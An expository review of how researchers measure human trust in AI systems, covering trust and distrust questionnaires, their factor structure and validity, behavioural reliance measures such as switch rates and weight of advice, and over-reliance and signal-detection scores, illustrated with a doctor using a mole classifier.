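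Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many groups the items form. It assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the correlations between items. If trust and distrust are opposites, one factor should be enough, because anyone who rates a machine as more dependable should rate it as correspondingly less deceptive. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for groups without deciding in advance which items belong together, and confirmatory factor analysis to test a grouping they have already proposed.

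Scharowski and colleagues judged their models mainly by three measures of fit. RMSEA measures how poorly a model fits the observed relations between items, allowing for the model's complexity, and should be below 0.06. SRMR is the typical size of the differences between the predicted and observed relations, and should be no more than 0.08. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and should be at least 0.95. These cut-offs are conventions, so a model with an RMSEA of 0.061 is not much worse than one with 0.059.

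A scale is valid if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. It has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of related things. For example, people who readily trust machines in general should tend to give a particular machine higher trust scores. It has discriminant validity, also called divergent validity, if it doesn't correlate too closely with measures of different things. If a trust scale correlated almost perfectly with a scale of how much people like a machine, it would add little to the liking scale. Researchers also check whether people give higher trust scores to better systems.

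### Testing the scale on chatbots and cars

Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and kept 1,485 after removing unusable responses. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other.

The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city. In a staged scene, the bad car approached a crosswalk and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the twelve statements, with "AI" in place of "system". They then filled in questionnaires about their emotions and their trust in that situation,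 and rated the scenario's risk from 0 to 100.

| Video | Average risk | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 8 | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 46 | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe drive | 39 | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, pedestrian in danger | 89 | 2.06 | 4.95 |

People trusted the working systems much more. Whether the system worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. Whether it was a car or a chatbot accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in either score, although participants found the cars much riskier. The scale can therefore distinguish a good system from a bad one, but this was an easy test because the bad chatbot made errors as obvious as saying the sky is brown. The scale may not distinguish a classifier that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

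The single-factor model missed all three cut-offs for good fit, with an RMSEA of 0.157, an SRMR of 0.085 and a CFI of 0.887. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. Its SRMR of 0.051 and CFI of 0.952 met the cut-offs, but its RMSEA of 0.103 was still well above the 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues had set. The RMSEA may be high partly because "deceptive" and "underhanded" are almost synonyms, so ratings of them correlate more strongly than a general distrust factor would predict.

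The trust and distrust scores correlated at about −0.70. If the two attitudes were exact opposites, we would expect a correlation of about −0.91 rather than −1, because of random inconsistency in people's answers. The expected value is −√(0.94 × 0.88), where 0.94 is alpha for the trust items and 0.88 is alpha for the distrust items.

Part of the −0.70 correlation also comes from differences between the videos. Bad systems received low trust and high distrust scores, and good systems the reverse, so the two scores look more closely opposed across all the videos than they are among people who saw the same one. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation within a typical video was only about −0.46. So knowing how much someone trusts a particular system still tells us fairly little about how much they distrust it, at least as these items measure it.

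As Scharowski and colleagues had predicted for convergent validity, trust scores correlated strongly with situational trust (0.85) and more weakly with positive emotions (0.41) and negative emotions (−0.32). The evidence for discriminant validity is less convincing. Scharowski and colleagues argue that the two trust scales measure different things because their correlation is less than perfect, but this is a weak test. By the same reasoning, trust and distrust are much more clearly distinct, since their correlation is weaker.

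Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores, without reversing any ratings or combining all twelve. They also urge researchers to check how the scale performs in their own data before interpreting the scores. Researchers whose study is too small for this can share their data so that others can combine it with data from similar studies.

### Cutting twelve items to three

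The twelve-item scale takes too long to answer after every few decisions, so researchers usually give it only at the end of a task. This makes it hard to see how trust grows, or how it recovers after an error. McGrath, Lack and colleagues therefore tested the full scale and then made a short version in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the first two studies, 270 participants per study in the United States read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or another AI application. The first study varied how well the system performed. The second varied its integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. For every application, people who read about the better system reported much more trust, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

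Convergent validity was mixed. People who generally trusted machines tended to report more trust in the application, though less consistently when it performed badly. People who generally trusted other humans mostly did not report more trust in it. McGrath and colleagues point out that many models include a general readiness to trust without specifying whether that means trusting people or machines. Their results suggest that researchers should measure the two separately.

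Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with demographics, general readiness to trust and the quality of the system, they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. But the intention items, such as whether respondents would follow the system's recommendation, came right after the trust items and closely resembled them. People also may not act as they say they would, so this is weak evidence about behaviour.

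To make the short version, McGrath and colleagues looked for items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with intentions to use the system. They chose three statements, about confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability, and whether the respondent can trust it. They tested the short version in a study of performance with 182 participants and a study of integrity with 180. In each study, some participants received all twelve items and others received only the three. Both versions detected the difference between good and bad systems and predicted intentions about equally well.

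Alpha for the three items was 0.97. By the formula above, this requires an average correlation of about 0.92, so respondents treated the three statements as nearly the same question. This consistency is useful for tracking one attitude over time, but it also means the short version measures a very narrow part of trust. It has no distrust items, and "reliable" is the only one of the three that is clearly cognitive.

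None of the three items mentions fairness or integrity, but scores still fell when the assistant lacked integrity. McGrath and colleagues consider this a strength, since a short scale that is sensitive to several kinds of fault is useful. But a low score does not show what the fault was. Someone who thinks the assistant is recommending an expensive phone plan to earn a commission may give it the same rating as someone who thinks it can't do arithmetic.

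### Two attitudes, or two ways of wording an item?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because ratings of the two correlated at −0.95 to −0.96. But their participants were rating words, and people who agree that "honest" and "deceitful" are opposites may still be both confident in a particular machine and wary of it.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors when people rated AI systems. The item about wariness belonged partly to both, but fitted better with distrust. They still kept the single score because the twelve items had high internal consistency, as measured by alpha. This is not a good reason, because two distinct groups of items can also produce a high alpha.

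Scharowski and colleagues think the two factors probably reflect two attitudes. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust and distrust are different ways of coping with uncertainty. Someone who trusts a system disregards the possible bad outcomes and takes the risk, while someone who distrusts it keeps those outcomes in mind and takes precautions. The two attitudes might also go with different emotions. In the experiment with videos, positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were trust with the sign reversed, each kind of emotion should correlate equally strongly with both.

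They also describe a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to supply scientific references. This person could be described as having high trust and high distrust at once, or equally as having high trust in one contract and low trust in another, to use Jacovi and colleagues' term. The second description needs only a single scale from distrust to trust for each contract. The new doctor is a better example of what a single scale can miss. She neither trusts nor distrusts the classifier, because she knows nothing about it. Someone with strong evidence both for and against trusting it might also score in the middle, but a developer would have to treat these two people very differently.

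The main alternative explanation is that the second factor comes from the wording. Some respondents skim or misread unfavourable statements, or are reluctant to agree with them. Their answers to these statements are then correlated for reasons unrelated to distrust, and this correlation can appear as a separate factor in the analysis. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and cite usability and website-design questionnaires whose factor structure was distorted in this way. They reply that theory independently supports the distinction between trust and distrust, and that the structure of an attitude should not be settled by statistics alone.

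The twelve statements can't settle the dispute, because all the distrust statements are unfavourable and all the trust statements are favourable. The evidence from emotions has a similar weakness. People who are reluctant to agree with unfavourable statements about an AI may also be reluctant to report feeling upset or afraid, which would strengthen the correlation between distrust and negative emotions.

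*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a survey in China, used a six-item scale of people's general readiness to trust automated technology. Two of the items were meant to measure beliefs about competence, but one was favourable and the other expressed wariness. Answers to the two were barely correlated, even after the wariness item was reverse-scored. Two possible explanations are hard to separate: people may have misread the wariness item, or the two items may never have measured the same belief, since someone can be wary of a machine without thinking it incompetent.

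A better test would separate what a statement is about from whether it is worded favourably. Researchers could add unfavourable statements that express only a low opinion of the system's performance, such as "the system is unreliable", and favourable statements about distrust, such as "I can let my guard down with this system". If people's answers grouped by wording, the second factor would probably be an artefact. If "unreliable" grouped with "reliable", and letting one's guard down grouped with wariness, the case for two separate attitudes would be much stronger. Shang and colleagues' adjective pairs can't be used for this test, because each pair puts its two adjectives at opposite ends of a single scale.

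For now, reporting two scores is safer because readers who prefer a single score can calculate it, but many studies still report only one. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, for example, used a different trust questionnaire, reversed its three items about risk and caution, and added them to the rest. Alpha was 0.87, which is good, but it doesn't show whether those three items belonged in the total.

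### Common weaknesses and what to do about them

For their review, Aquilino and colleagues searched three databases for work published before December 2023 and narrowed 1,283 articles to 45 studies. They excluded conference papers and studies that used a single item, because they wanted research with sound measurement. Much research on human-AI interaction appears at conferences, so measurement across the field may be worse than in their sample. Even within the sample, researchers used a wide range of items, but these tended to match their definitions of trust. Nearly every study that defined trust in cognitive terms also had cognitive items.

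Many researchers reword a validated scale to fit their own system, for example by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that this happens in more than half of publications. Even a small change like this can affect the answers, because people evaluate a technology differently depending on what it is called. Few researchers check whether the reworded scale still works. They could repeat the factor analysis, or at least publish the exact wording and the answers to each item.

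McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, who counted 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology and found that researchers most often used custom measures, many with only one item. Researchers can't calculate internal consistency from a single item, and any quirk in its wording affects every answer. When studies use different items, it is also hard to tell whether their results differ because trust differed or because the items measured different things.

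Single items are still useful because researchers can repeat them after every case. In *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess autism watched a series of videos and rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the AI's decision about each one. A general questionnaire at the end would not have shown whether their trust varied between cases. But the researchers had piloted the items with only two professionals, to check that they were understandable, not to validate them. Researchers who use single items could use the three-item scale for some cases, or give a full scale once and check whether the single ratings agree with it.

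When existing scales don't fit a system, researchers can build a new one and test it. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes one built for medical AI, with predictions about cancer and health as the example. The researchers wrote and evaluated items for people who are not medical experts, gave the items to a sample, and tested the number of factors, reliability and validity. Building a scale takes much longer than changing a few words in an existing one, and the new scale may not work for chatbots or cars.

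The order of items can affect answers too. The scale by Jian and colleagues puts all five distrust statements before the seven trust statements. Gutzwiller and colleagues asked in 2019 whether the scale has a positive bias, meaning that it makes people appear more trusting than they are. Item order could cause such a bias, since a respondent who has just denied that a mole classifier is deceptive and underhanded may feel that it deserves a favorable rating. Researchers can guard against this by varying the item order between participants. Without that precaution, a score above the midpoint of 4 is not good evidence that people trust a system more than they distrust it. Comparisons between groups are safer if the order affects every group equally.

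Some questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, which is what people think the system is like, rather than how much they trust it. Aquilino and colleagues found three studies that did this openly, but the problem is more widespread because many items in trust scales only describe the machine, as do all of Shang and colleagues' adjective pairs. A doctor may rate a classifier as competent, consistent and careful and still not trust it to assess a mole under a patient's fingernail. The preprint *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* correctly names what its scale for language models measures, but then suggests using the scale to track changes in users' trust.

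These items are worth keeping, because a measure of cognitive trust has to include beliefs about the system. But a study should also ask whether people would be willing to depend on the system for a particular task.

Trust requires some vulnerability, but many participants have nothing to lose. People who watched a chatbot compare mice and elephants rated the risk in that scenario at 8 out of 100 on average, so their ratings may reflect how good the chatbot seemed more than how much they trusted it. McGrath and colleagues ran a pilot study to check that people saw some risk in the situations they would read about. This was sensible, but the risk was still to someone in a story. Researchers can give participants a real stake by paying them for correct decisions, or by studying people who use a system in their own work.

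## Measuring trust by what people do

Researchers can also record what people do with a system's output instead of asking what they think of it. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers on trust in AI systems that help people make decisions. Of the 66 with quantitative data, 56 used questionnaires and 25 used records of behaviour, so some used both. Records of behaviour do not depend on how people interpret questionnaire items, and researchers can usually collect them without interrupting the task. They are also closer to what matters in practice, since a missed melanoma results from what the doctor did, not from her questionnaire answers. But people's reliance on a system is evidence of trust only to the extent that trust caused it.

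### Deciding before or after the advice

In the simplest experiment, participants see a case together with the system's recommendation and make one decision. Vereschak and colleagues found this arrangement in 46 studies. Another 14 used what psychologists call a judge-advisor design, which has three steps:

1. The participant, as the judge, sees the case without any advice and makes an initial decision.
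2. The participant sees the advisor's recommendation, which here comes from the AI system.
3. The participant makes a final decision, either keeping the initial one or changing it.

Suppose the doctor sees a mole together with the label "benign" and sends the patient home. The label may have persuaded her, or she may have thought the mole was benign anyway. A researcher could show the same moles to other doctors without the labels and estimate the labels' average effect on decisions, but this would not show whether the label changed her decision. In a judge-advisor experiment, she writes down "refer" or "send home" before seeing the label and decides again afterwards, so the researcher can see every decision that changed after the advice.

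The two-step design is now standard in studies that score whether people relied on AI advice when they should have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies. Twenty asked for a decision before and after the advice, and four showed the advice from the start, so at least two did both. The review excluded studies that measured only agreement or switching, so it does not show that researchers in general have adopted the design.

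The initial decision may itself change how people respond to the advice. A doctor who has already written "refer" has examined the mole and has reasons to compare with the classifier's label. She may also be reluctant to abandon a decision she has just made. Either effect would make her harder to persuade than a doctor who sees the label first. But a doctor who knows that advice is coming may put little thought into her first answer and then switch readily. Vereschak and colleagues considered it unclear how the order affects trust. They also point out that in real life people rarely receive a recommendation after deciding, and that all seven papers in their survey that studied working prototypes showed the recommendation immediately. The judge-advisor design therefore measures influence better, but in a slightly unusual situation.

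### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

If the doctor ends up with the classifier's answer on 85 of 100 moles, her agreement rate is 85%. Researchers can calculate this in either design. The switch rate requires an initial decision, because it counts only cases where the person first disagreed:

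switch rate = changes to the system's answer / initial disagreements with the system

Two doctors can have the same agreement rate and very different switch rates, even when neither changes an answer that already matches the classifier's.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Initially agreed with the classifier | 75 | 50 |
| Initially disagreed | 25 | 50 |
| Changed to the classifier's answer | 10 | 35 |
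| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Switch rate | 40% | 70% |

The first doctor mostly agreed with the classifier before she saw its labels, and when they disagreed, she usually kept her own answer. The second doctor's final answers matched the classifier's labels just as often, but only because she usually switched to its label when they disagreed. A researcher who had only the final agreement rates would think the classifier influenced both doctors equally.

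The switch rate also has weaknesses. It leaves out every case where the person agreed with the AI from the start, so a doctor who makes the same initial decisions as the classifier has no switch rate. It also depends on which cases they disagree about. If a doctor disagrees with the classifier mainly on moles she finds difficult, she may switch often because she is unsure of herself, even if she has a low opinion of the classifier.

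When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice, which they call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of melanoma at 20%, the classifier puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward the classifier's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

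The formula works poorly when the two initial estimates are close. If the doctor and the classifier both estimate 60%, the denominator is zero. If she estimates 58%, the classifier estimates 60% and she ends at 63%, the weight is 2.5, although she moved only five points. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice. Researchers have to decide whether to drop or cap such values, and they should report which they did, because a few extreme weights can dominate an average.

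Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. A doctor whose average weight is 0.5 may always move halfway to the classifier's estimate, or she may adopt half of its estimates and ignore the rest. If her estimates and the classifier's are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging the two is sensible even if she thinks highly of the classifier, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that she half trusts it.

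Authors name these measures differently. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) uses "compliance" for following an alarm or a recommendation, and "reliance" for leaving an automated system alone while it raises no alarm. In Vereschak and colleagues' list of measures, "reliance" means asking for a recommendation.

### Delegating, checking and hesitating

Kohn and colleagues list nine types of behaviour that researchers use to measure trust. Delegation means handing a task to the system before knowing what it will do, as when a clinic lets the classifier send out "benign" letters that no doctor has read. Kohn and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of trust because the person gives up control. Its opposite is intervention, such as a driver taking over from an automated parking system. Some experiments use games in which people can send money to the system, knowing that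 the amount may triple, and measure trust by how much they send. Vereschak and colleagues advise against such games because altruism and aversion to betrayal also affect the amount.

Checking means looking for confirmation before acting on an output, or monitoring the system while it works. Researchers usually interpret it as a sign of low trust, but how much people check also depends on the time and effort it takes. Some experiments simulate this by making people wait 30 seconds for each check. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people check more when they have too little to do.

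Both fast and slow responses can suggest trust. If a doctor accepts an AI's label quickly, this suggests she trusted it enough not to think it over. A slow reaction from a driver when an automated car fails also suggests trust, because the driver was not ready to take over. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which response they are timing and what a longer time would mean. Even then, a quick acceptance may only show that the case was easy. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction times as mixed.

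Physiological signals can show when a person's state changed without interrupting them, but not why it changed. Sweating raises the skin's electrical conductance during stress, but also during pleasant excitement and hard mental work. Heart rate has a similar problem, and none of the papers in Vereschak and colleagues' survey found a relationship between trust and either skin conductance or heart rate variability. Brain recordings can show surprise when a machine makes an error, but using them to measure trust in machines is still experimental. Eye tracking is better established. It precisely measures how often people check a system, which they tend to do more when they trust it less. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, and advise against using skin or heart signals as the main measure of trust.

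### Why none of these is trust

Each of these behaviours has causes other than trust, such as the doctor's full waiting room. People may use a chatbot they consider unreliable because they have no alternative, for example when they have to translate a letter tonight and know no translator. They may also agree with advice because they already thought the same, or check a system they trust because a mistake would be serious.

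People also compare the system with themselves. Kohn and colleagues cite a 1994 proposal by Lee and Moray that operators leave a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task by hand. If this is right, a drop in self-confidence increases reliance even if trust in the automation stays the same. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a harder task can make people depend more on automation even as its more frequent errors reduce their trust in it.

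In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students explained their thinking as they compared answers from AI systems and human experts. They similarly doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. The researchers attribute this to social factors that made AI easier to turn to than a human expert. Interviews cannot establish that these factors caused the reliance, but they show that low trust and high reliance can occur together in ordinary use.

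Kohn and colleagues call inferring trust from behaviour an inverse problem, because the researcher sees the behaviour and has to work out which of several possible causes produced it. They recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires. Vereschak and colleagues suggest calling the behavioural measures "trust-related behavioral measures", to remind readers that they do not measure the attitude of trust.

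### How well ratings predict reliance

If trust strongly influences reliance, people who report more trust should rely more. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on this correlation in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, where "dependence" means reliance. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

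*Show me the evidence* (2026), a newer experiment on fact-checking, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and how often people agreed with the AI's recommendation. Trust ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement (0.425 squared). Trust correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations, and accounted for about 7% of that variation. One participant gave the expected reason for checking the underlying evidence: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

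The overall correlation of 0.425 needs some caution, because the correlation between trust and agreement was negative in all three groups for which the paper gives separate figures (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall if the groups with more trust also agreed more, but the differences between groups would have to be very large. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports identical figures, apparently from the same data, but calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The two papers should therefore count as one result, and the change of name shows how easily researchers can confuse attitude with behaviour.

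Trust may affect what each person does even if its correlation with behavior across people is low. Suppose one doctor gives every system she likes a 6 out of 7 and another never goes above 4. Their ratings are a poor guide to which of them accepts more of a classifier's labels, but each may accept more on days when she rates the classifier higher than usual. To test this, researchers have to measure the same person repeatedly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a test in which people report their trust after each decision, and the researchers check whether it predicts switching the next time they disagree with the AI. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which a person's general readiness to trust did not predict reliance.

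People's ratings sometimes reflect an AI's quality better than their behaviour does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings of assistants mostly matched how much participants relied on them, with clear exceptions. Participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Among participants without feedback, ratings varied somewhat with the assistant's quality, but reliance did not. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that these participants noticed no difference in quality. They may have followed advice they thought was poor because they had no better idea of the answer.

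### What an experiment on trust needs

Vereschak and colleagues surveyed 83 papers and drew three requirements for experiments from the definitions of trust they found. Participants must be vulnerable, they must have positive expectations of the system, and researchers must not mistake behaviour for trust, which is an attitude. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and few of the definitions mentioned vulnerability.

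Vulnerability is the hardest element of trust to create in a laboratory. Vereschak and colleagues argue that an experiment without it measures confidence instead of trust. They found 12 studies with nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies whose incentives they examined, only 20 had real consequences for participants. Twelve of those 20 used money, but in eight of them participants could only win a bonus, not lose money they already had. Other studies made people wait a few seconds after each error or do tedious extra work.

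In 48 studies the consequences were virtual, such as lost game points, a simulated car crash or injury to an imaginary person. Participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. Those in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Vereschak and colleagues still accept virtual consequences, because people may behave more realistically if a simulation is immersive enough, but they want researchers to check whether it was.

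Researchers can create positive expectations by describing the system as competent or by making its first few recommendations correct. They can also keep its accuracy above a minimum. Vereschak and colleagues cite studies that put this minimum at 60% to 70%, below which an experiment is more likely to be about distrust. They think even 80% would be too low in medicine. Raising expectations makes sense in an experiment on what affects trust, but it would bias an evaluation of a particular product, because part of the trust would come from how the researchers introduced the system.

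Experiments also tend to be short, with participants using the system for about 35 minutes on average. Most of those who received feedback got it immediately. Only one study made people wait a day for it, and only one made them wait weeks. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how trust develops when feedback takes months, as it does for the doctor.

The survey covers one digital library up to January 2021, so some of these habits may have changed. But of the 22 more recent studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

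### Delegating to a teammate in a quiz

A quiz tournament avoids several of these problems because its players are experts and want to win. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams over 24 games. Before each round, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, which the players knew only by nicknames. The AIs were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. The question writers wrote the questions to be difficult for both people and machines.

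The game measured delegation and acceptance separately. In the first type of question, any player or AI could interrupt with an answer, but if it was wrong, the team lost five points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a decision to let it answer without review. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

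Teams made about 150 muting decisions. The paper's abstract gives 387 delegation decisions, but this is the number of responses to the first type of question. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. They also compared each decision with a policy that knew every question and answer in advance. By this standard, teams muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best time in 9%. Players usually have to see an AI make mistakes before they have any reason to mute it, so late muting does not necessarily show too much trust.

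The second type of question used a judge-advisor design. The team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from both AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Muted AI teammates still contributed, so a team could reject an AI's judgement about when to interrupt but still use its knowledge. Across 1,440 responses, 42.8% of initial answers were right, compared with 81.7% of final answers. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and always choosing the better one would have been right 77.6% of the time.

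Much of the acceptance came from teams that had no alternative they were confident in. In about half of the cases, the team had no initial answer or doubted the one it had, and in those cases it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. A wrong guess carries no penalty in this part of the game, so adopting the AI's answer is sensible even for a team that thinks the AI is probably wrong. These cases raise the overall acceptance rate but are weak evidence of trust.

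When teams had an initial answer, it could affect whether they used an AI's correct one. When the initial answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, confident teams failed to use the AI's answer in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. If one AI supported the wrong answer while the other gave the right one, teams failed to use the right one in 64.5% of cases, though there were only 31. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be partly right, but agreement from a second source is also a legitimate reason to be more confident, and the players could not know that this source was wrong.

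### Checking in ordinary conversations

Tournaments and laboratory tasks make people decide about every output, but in everyday use people can move on without deciding. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied everyday use in two collections of real conversations with language models. One contained conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and the other contained conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to let researchers record. Biswas and Lin paired each of the assistant's answers with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

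A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The model labelled the reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

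Users did not necessarily trust the other 71.3%. The records do not show whether they clicked on a source, searched the web or asked a friend. Someone who checked an answer elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting it, as would someone who doubted it but did not care enough to object. The 28.7% is also uncertain. A human coder agreed with 89% of a sample of the checking labels and 92% of a sample of the challenging labels, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

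Users scrutinized answers much more in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged at least 70% of answers in the most scrutinized tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges. A user who had just checked or challenged an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity, but this mostly reflected differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from −2.9 to +7.6 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

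Scrutiny also varied by task. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in the high-scrutiny group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. This need not mean that people trust language models less with technical problems. A user whose program still crashes after a suggested fix has an obvious reason to object, while a user who asked for a birthday poem may have nothing to check.

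## Scoring whether trust matches the system

Agreement and switch rates show how often people follow an AI, but not whether they follow it in the right cases. To score that, researchers need to know the correct answers. Suppose the doctor judges whether each of 100 moles is a melanoma, and researchers have biopsy results for all of them. She first answers alone, then sees the classifier's label and answers again. She gets 60 right on her own, and the classifier gets 80 right.

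| First answer and label | Moles | Final answer matches the label | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the classifier right | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 75 |

She never changes an answer that the classifier agrees with. When only the classifier is right, she switches to its label 18 times out of 30, and when only she is right, she keeps her answer 7 times out of 10. She ends up with 75 right answers, more than she got alone but fewer than the classifier got.

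### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest scores compare her final answers with the classifier's labels:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

She accepts 13 of the 20 wrong labels, so her over-reliance rate is 65%. She rejects 12 of the 80 right ones, so her under-reliance rate is 15%. Going by these rates, she seems to follow the classifier far too readily, although she makes almost the same number of mistakes of each kind. The rates differ so much because there are four times as many right labels as wrong ones.

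For ten of the 13 wrong labels she accepted, she had already given the same wrong answer, so the classifier failed to correct her but did not mislead her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to the usual rates for this reason. They also consider the difference ethically important, since persuading a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis is not the same as failing to correct her mistake.

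They therefore use a judge-advisor design and count only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. This gives two scores:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where only the person was right

The doctor scores 18/30 = 0.60 for relative AI reliance and 7/10 = 0.70 for relative self-reliance. By these scores, she seems slightly better at resisting bad advice than at taking good advice, which is the opposite of what the first two rates suggested. But the second score is based on only ten moles, so one different decision would change it by 0.10.

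Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, they probably relied on neither. Leaving these cases out is reasonable, but agreement can still do harm. If the AI confirms a doctor's wrong answer, she may stop looking when she would otherwise have asked a colleague.

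To score perfectly on both measures, people must also be able to recognise the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones. If all the classifier's errors were random, the doctor would do best to accept every label, which would give her a relative self-reliance of 0. A low score can therefore result from a sensible policy.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

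People may accept many wrong AI outputs either because they can't tell them from right ones or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two causes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have applied it to detecting AI errors.

The theory supposes that each label gives the doctor an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right labels give a stronger impression on average, but some wrong ones seem convincing too. She accepts a label if the impression is above a certain threshold. If H is the share of right outputs she accepts and F is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, then

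d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make, and it is 0 if she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold, which is negative if she tends to accept outputs and positive if she tends to reject them. Both formulas assume that the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread.

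For the doctor, H is 68/80 = 0.85 and F is 13/20 = 0.65. This gives a d′ of 0.65 and a c of −0.71, so she only weakly distinguishes the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones and tends to accept both.

But these figures include the 60 moles on which she and the classifier agreed from the start. If she had ignored the labels, her answers would still have matched 50 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, giving her a d′ of 0.32. Part of d′ therefore reflects her skill at judging moles rather than at judging the classifier.

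Researchers can avoid this by using only the 40 disagreements. H is then 0.60, the same as relative AI reliance, and F is 0.30, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Her d′ becomes 0.78 and her c +0.14. This c means she slightly prefers her own answer when she and the AI disagree, although she seems very ready to accept labels when all the moles are counted.

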